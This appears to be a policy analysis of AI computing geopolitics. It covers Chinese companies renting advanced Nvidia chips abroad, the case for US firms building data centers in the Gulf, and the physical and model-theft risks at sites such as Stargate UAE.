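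Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. This share excludes rented chips, such as those that ByteDance uses but a Malaysian company owns. If the rental estimates are right, Chinese companies could use roughly twice as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates they own.

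### Who rents from whom

The table lists five reported arrangements and compares each with the threshold of 12 million TPP above which a data center now needs a license. For the two rows that don't specify a chip, it assumes H100s, with eight in each server.

| Renter | Owner or operator | Size | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s, planned | 108 |
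| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 45 |
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | 100,000 chips, canceled | 132 |
| INF Tech | A data center in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 7 |
| An unnamed Chinese AI developer | A data center in Malaysia | About 300 servers | 3 |

ByteDance can use advanced Nvidia chips without owning them by renting from Aolani Cloud. Investors including a Singaporean venture-capital firm set up Aolani in late 2023, and it has leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Aolani planned to buy 500 racks of Blackwell chips for more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance wanted them for AI research outside China and to serve customers worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani owned only about $100 million of hardware at the time, and Tom's Hardware's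 *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reported that it was unclear who was paying for the rest.

The supplier, Aivres, is the US arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Aolani said that it complied with export rules and that its customers had no claim on the chips. Nvidia said the rules were designed to allow clouds outside China, which was the common reading at the time. But if ByteDance's payments financed the purchase, Aolani was closer to holding the chips for ByteDance than to renting out its own.

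Tencent's deal with the Japanese provider was worth $1.2 billion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Carnegie Endowment also found that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing power in contracts of five to seven years. Tencent's larger deal was a reported five-year lease with Oracle, which Oracle canceled in early November 2026 after US officials raised concerns. The figure of 2,300 chips for INF Tech comes from Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a vendor's blog post and a weak source, although ChinaTalk treats the company's chip count as confirmed.

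The most detailed account is of the smallest arrangement. According to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished as *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. They planned to train a model on rented servers there and take it back to China. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which would have taken months to send over the internet. The engineers' employer had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program because it would be hard to change much once they had left.

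The company had first rented through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began stricter audits, the data center asked it to use a Malaysian one, which both parties thought might attract less scrutiny. The episode also shows that slow connections to China need not keep Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, as ChinaTalk's April article suggested they would. Once the data is in the data center, the chips exchange data mostly with one another, so the distance to Beijing hardly matters.

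Most of the rented computing power that researchers can see is at a few sites. Epoch AI tracks large data centers individually, and ChinaTalk found that three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them and earns 69 percent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. This concentration makes renting easier to monitor than smuggling, but the 94 percent figure leaves out what Chinese companies rent in small amounts from "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialize in AI chips. Zakaria considered these small rentals the least understood part of the market.

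### Were recent Chinese models trained on Blackwells abroad?

Claims about Chinese companies renting computing power abroad often confuse whether a developer trained a model outside China with whether it used Blackwell chips. The evidence for training abroad is good. In November 2025 the Financial Times, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained parts of their Qwen and Doubao models in Singapore and Malaysia. But Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that the chips were mostly from the H100 and A100 families, which predate Blackwell.

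Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the broadest claim about Blackwells. He wrote on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models with them. ChinaTalk described his finding as a Blackwell "fingerprint" in six models. This is one person's analysis, and even if it is correct, it does not show where the chips were, because a B200 smuggled into China would presumably leave the same traces as one rented in Johor.

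The Financial Times named DeepSeek as the main exception to Chinese companies' move offshore. Then, in late 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was training on thousands of Nvidia Blackwell chips smuggled into China from data centers in Southeast Asia. If both reports are right, DeepSeek's models are evidence about smuggling rather than about renting computing power abroad.

| Models | Evidence | Outside China? | On Blackwells? |
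|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Doubao | Press investigation, unnamed sources | Yes, in part | Mostly older chips |
| Moonshot's | US government allegation, which China denies | Yes, in Thailand | Yes |
| DeepSeek's | Press investigation | No | Yes, smuggled |
| Six models from four developers | One researcher's post | Not shown | Yes |
| Tencent's Hunyuan | Company statement | Implied | Not stated |

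The White House said that Moonshot had used Nvidia Blackwell chips at a site in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. China's embassy called such accusations entirely unfounded. The US government may have intelligence to support the claim, but outsiders can't verify it.

Tencent's statement is indirect evidence, but it is the hardest to dismiss. After the November rule, its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be delayed, according to the Hindustan Times article *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Tencent would have little reason to tell investors this unless it had been counting on the chips it may lose.

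Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* is that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the first and largest stage of training. Big Chinese models therefore probably depend on foreign chips, though the job postings don't show how many of those chips are rented.

### Ban it or tolerate it?

Restricting chip purchases leaves most of the danger in place if Chinese companies can still rent computing power. In *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), a fellow at the Center for a New American Security argued that American cloud computing could supply the computing power China lacks. Many in Congress agree, and the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, though the Senate had yet to pass it in November, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure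 Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times).

Rented chips also tend to come in large clusters. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that a country's total computing power matters less than whether one developer can gather enough chips to match American training runs. ChinaTalk estimated in November that rented clusters made up a third of the computing power China could use to train its most advanced models, which was more than their share of China's total computing power.

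ChinaTalk modeled how far the November rule would set back Chinese developers by the end of 2028. For every 10 percentage points of rented computing power the rule actually stops, they would reach a given level of computing power a little over a month later. Stopping half would delay them by five or six months.

The effect on the models is probably smaller. IFP estimated that a 16-fold US advantage in training compute would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, training on the outputs of American models (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). If every doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time, each adds a little over three months. Taking away a third of China's computing power for advanced training would raise the advantage from 16-fold to 24-fold, a bit more than half a doubling. That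 would add about two months to the lead, or one after distillation. This arithmetic is crude and combines modeling by two organizations, but it suggests that a ban would help the United States without greatly changing its lead over China.

Some companies could suffer much more than the average. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing power. Lin also reports that Zhipu's next flagship model was already late by November 26. The rule can't explain much of that delay, because it was only a week old then and existing rentals could continue until February.

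People who would tolerate renting argue that Washington can monitor Chinese customers and cut them off. Oracle's cancellation shows that US officials can stop a lease with a few conversations, at least when the provider is American. Monitoring has worked less well. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would tell him. King knew of no provider that gave the government the figure either. Cutting off a customer also comes too late if it has finished training a model, because its engineers can take the model home, as those in Malaysia planned to do.

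The commercial argument for renting to Chinese companies is that it earns money for American suppliers. Many of the companies renting out the chips are Malaysian, Singaporean or Japanese, so the American share is largely the price of the chips, and what Nvidia would lose without these rentals depends on whether someone else will buy the chips. Early signs suggest that others will, at a slight discount. Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* that after sellers began cutting off cloud companies with any Chinese clients, rental prices for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had fallen about 7 percent in a month. Asian operators may lose more than Nvidia. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States.

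Renting abroad might also keep Chinese companies from buying Chinese chips. For now this effect must be small, because Chinese chips are scarce. Tom's Hardware put the 2026 supply from Chinese designers at up to 3.5 million chips, against demand of far more than 5 million, so Huawei can sell what it makes whether or not Alibaba rents computing power in Johor. The argument will be stronger once output has grown and developers have rewritten their software for Huawei's processors. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that H200 sales have not altered China's push for its own chips, so rentals probably won't either.

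A stronger objection to a ban is that smuggled chips might replace much of the computing power Chinese companies now rent. Tom's Hardware reported that more Chinese companies turned to leasing instead of smuggling when Nvidia more than halved its list of approved buyers in Asia, and a ban could push them back to smuggling. The reward for smuggling is already large, since a B300 system that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China this autumn. If smuggled chips replaced 80 percent of the lost rentals, Washington would gain almost nothing and lose a channel it could learn to watch. Most people who think computing power matters would find the ban worthwhile if that share were only 20 percent.

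Nobody has measured that replacement rate, or how much of the rented computing power is used for training and how much for ranking videos, which the rule exempts. The license applications due by February 17 could provide part of the answer, since operators will have to tell BIS how much computing power they provide to Chinese companies. BIS could publish the total without naming customers.

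## Do US companies need to build abroad?

The argument for building abroad starts from a shortage of electricity at home. Yet the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). US companies have since announced very large sites abroad, but few of them have chips running.

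### Announcements and working capacity

The table lists large projects abroad by or for US companies, plus one non-American site in Malaysia for comparison. It leaves out smaller and less documented projects, including some in India and Europe. "None confirmed" means no public report confirms working AI capacity at the site.

| Site | Owner or builder | Announced power | Operating now | Latest status |
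|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | G42, with US companies | 5,000 MW | None confirmed | Plans under revision, September 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase | G42, with OpenAI, Oracle and others | 1,000 MW | None confirmed | First 200 MW due in 2026 |
| xAI in Saudi Arabia | xAI | 500 MW | None confirmed | Under construction, spring 2026 |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Microsoft | Not given ($15.2 billion) | Not reported | Under construction, spring 2026 |
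| US-operated sites in Qatar | Not named | About 400 MW, for 200,000 chips | None confirmed | Agreement in November 2026 |
| Mumbai, India | Colt | 100 MW | Open, current power not reported | Opened six years after Colt bought the land |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | DayOne | Not given | 473 MW | Main customer probably ByteDance |

The figures for xAI and Microsoft come from Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*. The Malaysian figure comes from Epoch AI and covers only computing equipment. If ChinaTalk is right about DayOne's main customer, the largest working site in the table mostly serves a Chinese company.

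Accounts of Stargate UAE's progress differ. The UAE's ambassador said in May 2026 that the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). An executive at a state-owned AI company said work never stopped during the war with Iran, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first phase as almost finished. But in late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) still called the project's progress unclear.

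The first 200 megawatts should hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the events company Informa Connect. G42's own license covered only about a third as many until the July rule removed the limit.

US sites are much further along. The table gives the five largest that Epoch AI tracks.

| US site | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million |
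| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1.02 million |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 0.77 million |
| Total | 4,419 MW | 4.85 million |

These figures are capacities, and a site may draw less power. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even allowing for that, the five sites have many times the power of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. The whole Middle East has only about 1 gigawatt of data center capacity of all kinds, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 planned, according to industry figures in EnterpriseAM.

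Spending is just as lopsided. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest about $745 billion in 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Stargate UAE's full gigawatt will cost $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. That is 4 percent of what the four companies expect to spend in one year, and it will be spread over several years of construction. It is also close to the typical US price per gigawatt in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so building in Abu Dhabi does not appear to be much cheaper.

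### Power and grid connections

US companies have trouble getting electricity. According to International Energy Agency figures reproduced by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, connecting a new data center to the grid typically takes one to three years in the United States, and up to seven in Northern Virginia. Large transformers take more than two years to deliver in North America, and sometimes five.

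New power plants wait even longer. In 2024, the median plant above 20 megawatts needed 30 months to get its connection request approved and another 35 to start selling power. The National's figure of 2,300 gigawatts in the US queue probably refers mostly to such plants. If so, it indicates how slowly supply can grow but is a poor measure of how many data centers are waiting.

Many companies avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. xAI uses about 460 megawatts of them at its first Colossus site in Tennessee. In the United States, generating on site can save a year or more, but the electricity usually costs more, and the approach becomes difficult at several gigawatts. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold its output through 2028. A company that didn't order early may therefore be unable to get power quickly from either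 the grid or its own turbines.

The UAE has to build new power supply as well. It used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which data centers used about 3. Running the full 5-gigawatt campus all year would take about 44 terawatt-hours, adding about a quarter to national demand. A solar and battery project due in 2027 will supply 1 gigawatt around the clock, and a gas plant for data centers will supply another. The UAE's advantage is that state-backed companies plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together, whereas a US developer has to deal with separate utilities, regulators and landowners.

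In late 2024, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress warned about US electricity supply, telling Transformer that the United States could probably build only a few 5-gigawatt data centers by 2030. The five largest US sites now total slightly less than 5 gigawatts combined, so his forecast may still prove right. But companies do not need 5 gigawatts in one place if they spread their chips over several smaller sites.

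### How much time the UAE saves

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also built the cost model that Just Security cited in its article on the July rule, which two of them helped write. They estimate that before the war, a 100-megawatt data center took 22 months to get running in the UAE and 24 in the United States, measured from when a project has its permits and power arrangements to when its first chips run.

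The model adds up a data center's costs and revenue in each of ten countries. Its main inputs are:

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Site | New 100 MW data center with Nvidia GB200 chips |
| Lifetime | 12 years, plus a final value of 8 times average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation |
| Revenue | $10 per chip-hour at first, falling as newer chips arrive; the same in every country |
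| Use of the chips | 70% of the time |
| Replacement of chips | Every 4 years |
| Computing equipment | About 70% of capital cost, at similar prices worldwide |
| US electricity | 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Discount rate | About 6% a year after inflation |
| US building time | Average of 18 months with on-site gas and 30 months with a grid connection |

At $10 an hour and 70 percent use, a chip earns about $5,100 a month, so about 39,000 chips would earn the "nearly $200 million" a month that the researchers expect from such a site at first.

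Over its life, the US data center is worth about $10 billion. A one-year delay would cost it $543 million, compared with $441 million if the price of electricity doubled. Most of the loss from a delay comes from receiving the money later. At a discount rate of 6 percent, $10 billion received a year later is worth $566 million less. The researchers also argue that a developer that gets its chips late falls behind its competitors. The $543 million does not seem to include that loss, so a delay could cost much more for a company racing to release the best model.

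Before the war, the UAE site was worth 3.5 percent more than the US one, or about $350 million. Its two-month head start should account for about $120 million of that, based on the $178 million cost of a three-month delay, though the model discounts by whole years and handles short delays unevenly. The rest presumably comes from differences in taxes and other costs. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a separate comparison of a 100-megawatt site in each country, found that total costs were about the same and energy costs were lower in the United States.

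Even the two-month head start is doubtful. Phillips-Robins and colleagues used 20 US projects, which averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 with a grid connection. They added about five months to both figures because queues were getting longer and the sample favored fast projects. Without that adjustment, the US average would be 19 months, three months shorter than the UAE's.

The UAE figure is based largely on Stargate UAE, which was unfinished. GovAI noted that nobody had yet built a data center of 100 megawatts or more in the country. By comparison, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, got its first 147 megawatts running in 13 months.

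For the war, the researchers tried two sets of assumptions:

| | Extra delay | Extra construction cost, excluding computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, share of capital cost | UAE site's value compared with US site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 12 months | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

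The assumed insurance costs look low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of insurance in the Gulf rose to 5 percent of the insured value after the fighting began. If that price lasted and a company insured its whole site, the UAE would do worse than the table suggests.

The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reported that state-backed Emirati firms continued work during the war. The chief executive of Pure Data Center Group, however, said his company had paused investment decisions in the region, according to The Next Web. A government can keep building for strategic reasons when a private developer would wait.

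US delays could still strengthen the case for building abroad. The 24-month estimate assumes a favorable state such as Texas, which paused approvals in August 2026. If the typical US project took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth of the ten countries, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. A US company worried about delays could build in Finland or Canada rather than in the Gulf.

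US companies would not avoid the queue by building in most of Europe. The model's estimates are 34 months for the United Kingdom and 42 for Germany, and one 720-megawatt project in Northumberland, England, is expected to open in 2030 and be finished in 2036. A US company that builds in Germany anyway must have a reason other than speed.

### Foreign money

The largest US companies can pay for their own data centers, but they increasingly borrow to do so. According to LaC News24, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers' spending could exceed their cash flow by about $163 billion in 2027. Investors have so far lent them the money. Foreign capital matters more to companies with smaller profits, such as OpenAI, and to those that already depend on debt, such as Oracle.

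Gulf investors don't need a data center in the Gulf to invest in AI. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026 and has also backed OpenAI and xAI. G42's subsidiary Core42 is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. MGX is also investing in a data center near Paris for the French developer Mistral.

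Still, Emirati investment and access to US chips are part of the same bargain, so the UAE might invest less if Washington or the companies stopped the Abu Dhabi project. Emirati capital is therefore a reason to keep the UAE satisfied, but it doesn't mean US companies lack the funds to build at home.

### Customers and data rules

Supporters of the Abu Dhabi campus often mention that half the world's population lives close to it. The benefit depends on how fast a customer needs an answer. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. Mumbai is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi and 13,000 from Virginia, so a signal from Mumbai needs at least 20 milliseconds for the round trip to Abu Dhabi and 130 to Virginia. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to write a report will not notice the difference. In a spoken conversation, or when software makes dozens of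 requests one after another, the delays can add up.

Prices suggest that most customers won't pay much to have a data center nearby. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared what Google and Amazon charged for Hopper-class chips in January 2026 and found that prices in most of the countries they studied fell within a 10 percent band. The exception was South Korea, where prices were 23 percent higher.

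Rules on where data may be kept are a stronger reason to build abroad. If a government will not let its records leave the country, a US company cannot serve it from data centers in the United States. Yasir Atalan of CSIS told EnterpriseAM that non-sensitive data already moves abroad through the cloud, "but not the government data". Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that Stargate UAE would have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

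But local demand is too small to justify a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's data centers used about 340 megawatts on average in 2025 (3 terawatt-hours over the year), and the campus's capacity would be nearly 15 times that. Most of it would have to serve foreign customers or train models. Data-residency rules give little reason to serve foreign customers from the UAE, because an Indian bank that must keep its records in India cannot store them in either the US or Abu Dhabi.

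Extra sales can still outweigh higher costs. In the cost model, 5 percent more revenue raises a data center's value by about 8.5 percent. At that rate, a company that expected about 4.6 percent more revenue in the UAE than in the United States would break even there under the prolonged-war assumptions. A company with a large Emirati contract could reasonably build there, but it would have little reason to if it could sell the same computing power from Texas.

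### Does a chip sent abroad leave one fewer at home?

Supporters of rationing, including backers of the GAIN AI Act, object that chips are scarce, so each one sent to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for American sites. This is largely true over a year or two, because chipmakers cannot quickly expand production. Samsung expects the gap between supply and demand for AI memory, which the chips need, to widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026).

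The opposing view is that the United States is short of electricity rather than chips. On this view, a chip that would sit in a warehouse in Ohio is more useful in a working data center abroad. One Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now". High prices for renting chips are consistent with either view, since a shortage of chips or of powered buildings would raise them.

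The timing of deliveries supports the objection. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so if a US site is delayed, its supplier can send them to another US site that is ready. Exports therefore take nothing from American users only if no US site with power could use more chips, which seems unlikely while memory is in short supply. If companies commit to delivery dates years ahead, as the researchers think they may, more chips could end up waiting for power.

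Who owns the chips also matters. Four-fifths of the UAE's reported chip quota is meant for US companies, so American developers could still use those chips even though they would be outside the United States. They could not use the fifth meant for G42. The UAE has promised to finance matching data centers in the United States, but this does not solve the problem, because those data centers would need chips from the same limited supply.

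If the UAE filled its reported quota with B200s, it would receive about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year, nearly a quarter of what the five largest US sites hold. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 in November 2025 equal about 80,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 percent of that US total. Exports to the Gulf so far can't have taken much from American users, but at the planned scale they would take a noticeable amount.

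### Training models and serving users

Companies gain little from training a large model close to their customers. Training requires many chips and a large supply of power in one place. A foreign site helps if it can provide that power sooner than any US site.

The original plan for Abu Dhabi, which put 5 gigawatts on a single campus, might have done so. Splitting it among several sites, as Reuters' sources expect, would make it less suitable for the largest training runs. The cost model doesn't show how a 5-gigawatt campus there would compare with one in the US, because it is based on a 100-megawatt data center, which is no longer large enough to train the most advanced models.

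Serving users is easier to spread across sites. Each request needs only a small part of a data center, so a company can divide its customers among sites of 50 or 100 megawatts. This lets it keep government data where the law requires and shorten the delay for voice services. Revenue from customers it could not otherwise reach may justify a slower or more expensive site, and that revenue explains building in Germany better than any shortage of American power does.

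US companies therefore need some capacity abroad to serve customers with strict data rules, and a company that cannot get power at home needs to look elsewhere. Gulf investment and a possible head start of two months are attractive, but most companies could do without them. A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is best understood as insurance against worse delays in the United States. GovAI also suggested that motive, along with subsidies and the business an investment might bring. The insurance will look worthwhile if US grid connections get much slower, but for now the same companies are opening larger sites in Tennessee, Indiana and Texas.

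## Are data centers abroad safe and under US control?

A data center in Abu Dhabi faces other risks even if it keeps Chinese companies out. The site is well within range of Iranian drones and missiles, and Iran attacked American data centers in the Gulf in 2026. Anyone who broke into its systems could copy the AI models running there. The more chips US companies place in one country, the more bargaining power its government has.

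### The strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026. At about 4:30 p.m. local time the next day, "objects" struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in the UAE and started a fire, according to the company's first notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. By late on March 2, AWS had confirmed that two of its UAE sites were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third site, in Bahrain. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported that water used in firefighting caused further damage.

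AWS divides each region into "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centers, so that customers who spread their systems over several zones can keep working if one fails. In both countries, the war damaged more than one zone.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 1–2 | Strikes on two UAE sites and near one in Bahrain | Fires, structural damage and power cuts |
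| April | Disruption of a second zone in Bahrain | Whole Bahrain region unavailable |
| July 21 | Iran claimed a cruise missile strike on Amazon in Bahrain | Unverified |
| September 15 | AWS update on repairs | No access to the Bahrain region, or to data held only in one of three UAE zones |

After the first strike on Bahrain, AWS advised customers to move their systems to other regions, and most did so before April. The company has exhausted every option for recovering the systems of customers who didn't move, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). It plans another update on Bahrain in early 2027, so the disruption will probably last at least ten months.

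The July strike is harder to confirm. Just Security treats it as fact, but Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, reported only that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed it, without independent confirmation. The Bahrain region had already been down since April, so the outage doesn't show whether the strike happened.

Banking apps and company systems across the region failed in March. The UAE has strict rules on where data may be kept, but it let some organizations move theirs abroad. More than six months later, over 130 computing services at the Abu Dhabi site were still disrupted and only five had been restored, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times.

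These were ordinary cloud facilities. AI data centers are usually much larger, which makes them easier to hit. The Journal estimates that they cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, including servers, so the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would be worth at least $10 billion. A developer can keep copies of its models in another country, so a strike wouldn't necessarily destroy them. The chips would be harder to replace, because the first phase should hold about 100,000 of them and no cloud company is likely to have that many idle while chips are scarce.

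### The threats against Stargate UAE

In late March the IRGC published a list of 18 companies it might attack, including G42 and several US technology companies. On April 3 it released a video showing the Stargate UAE site on a map. According to IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), a military spokesman threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of infrastructure with American shareholders if the United States struck Iranian power plants.

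Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran targeted during the war. A data center there would be in danger even if Iran had no interest in AI.

The threats continued in the autumn. In an interview that CNN published on November 29, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's national security council, said Iran could strike American data centers under construction in the region if Trump resumed the war. He predicted an economic crisis in the United States worse than that of 1929. But experts CNN consulted expected such attacks to hurt the Gulf economies far more than the American one, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Uvrhneme americkou ekonomiku do nové hospodářské krize, varuje Írán*. Their view is consistent with the small amount of AI computing power US companies have running in the Gulf so far.

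Iran can still raise the cost of building in the Gulf without causing a depression. According to the Journal, OpenAI was to take a fifth of the 5-gigawatt campus but had not signed a lease by September. But Amazon and Microsoft still planned to open data centers in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year, and work on more than $100 billion of AI projects across the Gulf had generally continued, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Oracle is adding sites in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but prefers not to disclose all their locations, one of its executives said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026).

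Emirati officials are considering spreading the campus over several locations and putting some facilities underground. Reuters' sources also described drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. Spreading out the campus would limit what one missile can destroy, but it would give the air defenses more places to protect. Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war, and a few were enough to disable Amazon's sites.

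It is unclear who would pay for this protection. In June 2025, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, proposed that Congress make US companies building data centers in the Gulf contribute $3 billion a year to defend them, according to Parkiet's *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej* (2025). The companies would split this amount, but each year it would equal a tenth of the reported cost of Stargate UAE. If they don't pay, American or Emirati taxpayers will in effect subsidize the data centers.

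### How someone could steal a model

A data center that runs a model needs a complete copy of the model's weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, which would fit on any of the 60 hard drives that Chinese engineers carried to Malaysia in 2025, which held about 1.3 terabytes each. A thief would still need chips to run the model, but a single theft could give a Chinese developer a model that the chip controls are meant to make it spend years and billions of dollars developing.

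A data center abroad exposes AI models to people whom the American developer and the US government have less power over. The host country's police can enter the building, and its government can put pressure on local employees. Keeping models at home does not remove the risk of theft, since hackers can attack a data center in Virginia too. Encryption protects a model's weights while they are stored or sent, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Recent processors can do this in a protected area of the chip, which makes theft harder but doesn't rule out an attack by someone with access to the hardware.

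Vetting staff is also harder in a country that relies on foreign workers. Just Security cites an estimate that about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists studied there, compared with nearly 70 percent in the United States. A background check on a technician in Abu Dhabi may therefore depend on records from several other countries.

The host government might want the model for itself. In *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (2025), Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies pointed to the UAE's record of using technology to spy on its citizens. An American developer can limit its losses by serving only older models from the Gulf, but not if it trains a new model there, because the new model's weights are on site from the start.

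### What Washington requires

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights and set security standards for foreign sites. Now that the rule has ended, the only safeguards left are the conditions in individual chip licenses and whatever security the companies choose.

Those conditions are mostly secret. Even for Qatar, where the Commerce Department said the conditions cover areas including physical and remote access, it did not say what a data center must do. *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East*, an analysis by the Washington think tank American Security Project, called for BIS to spell out its requirements. It also noted that BIS had laid off staff in 2025 and lost $20 million of its budget, so BIS may struggle to check compliance even if the terms are clear.

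G42's July 2026 exemption ended such conditions for its new chips, though those on earlier shipments presumably still apply. The Federal Register notice preserves general controls on dangerous uses, but these do not set rules for how G42 guards its server rooms. Just Security concluded that the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf to protect model weights.

American developers have their own reasons to be careful, because they could lose their lead over competitors if a model were stolen. OpenAI or Microsoft can refuse to put its best models in a data center it doesn't trust. But a company in a hurry for computing power may accept a risk that the government would not, since the company would bear only part of the damage if the weights reached a foreign military.

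Outsiders have never seen the security terms set for G42, so they cannot judge whether it has met them. Its promise to break with China is easier to check.

### G42's ties to China

According to the American Security Project, G42 was accused in 2022 reports of passing advanced American chips to China, including some allegedly used to improve Chinese missiles. Under pressure from Washington and as part of its 2024 deal with Microsoft, G42 reportedly removed up to $2 billion of Chinese hardware from its data centers and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance.

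In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the stakes had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, also oversees Lunate, so the same official kept control of the shares. Other parts of the Emirati state also kept their ties to China:

| Tie to China | What remained |
|---|---|
| Investment | In 2026, the state fund Mubadala, a minority shareholder in G42, still invested in China |
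| Cloud services | In 2025, the Emirati government's online platform, TAMM, relied on Tencent Cloud |
| Official contacts | In February 2025, 140 senior officials visited China to discuss investment, including in new technologies |
| Trade | China was the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023 |

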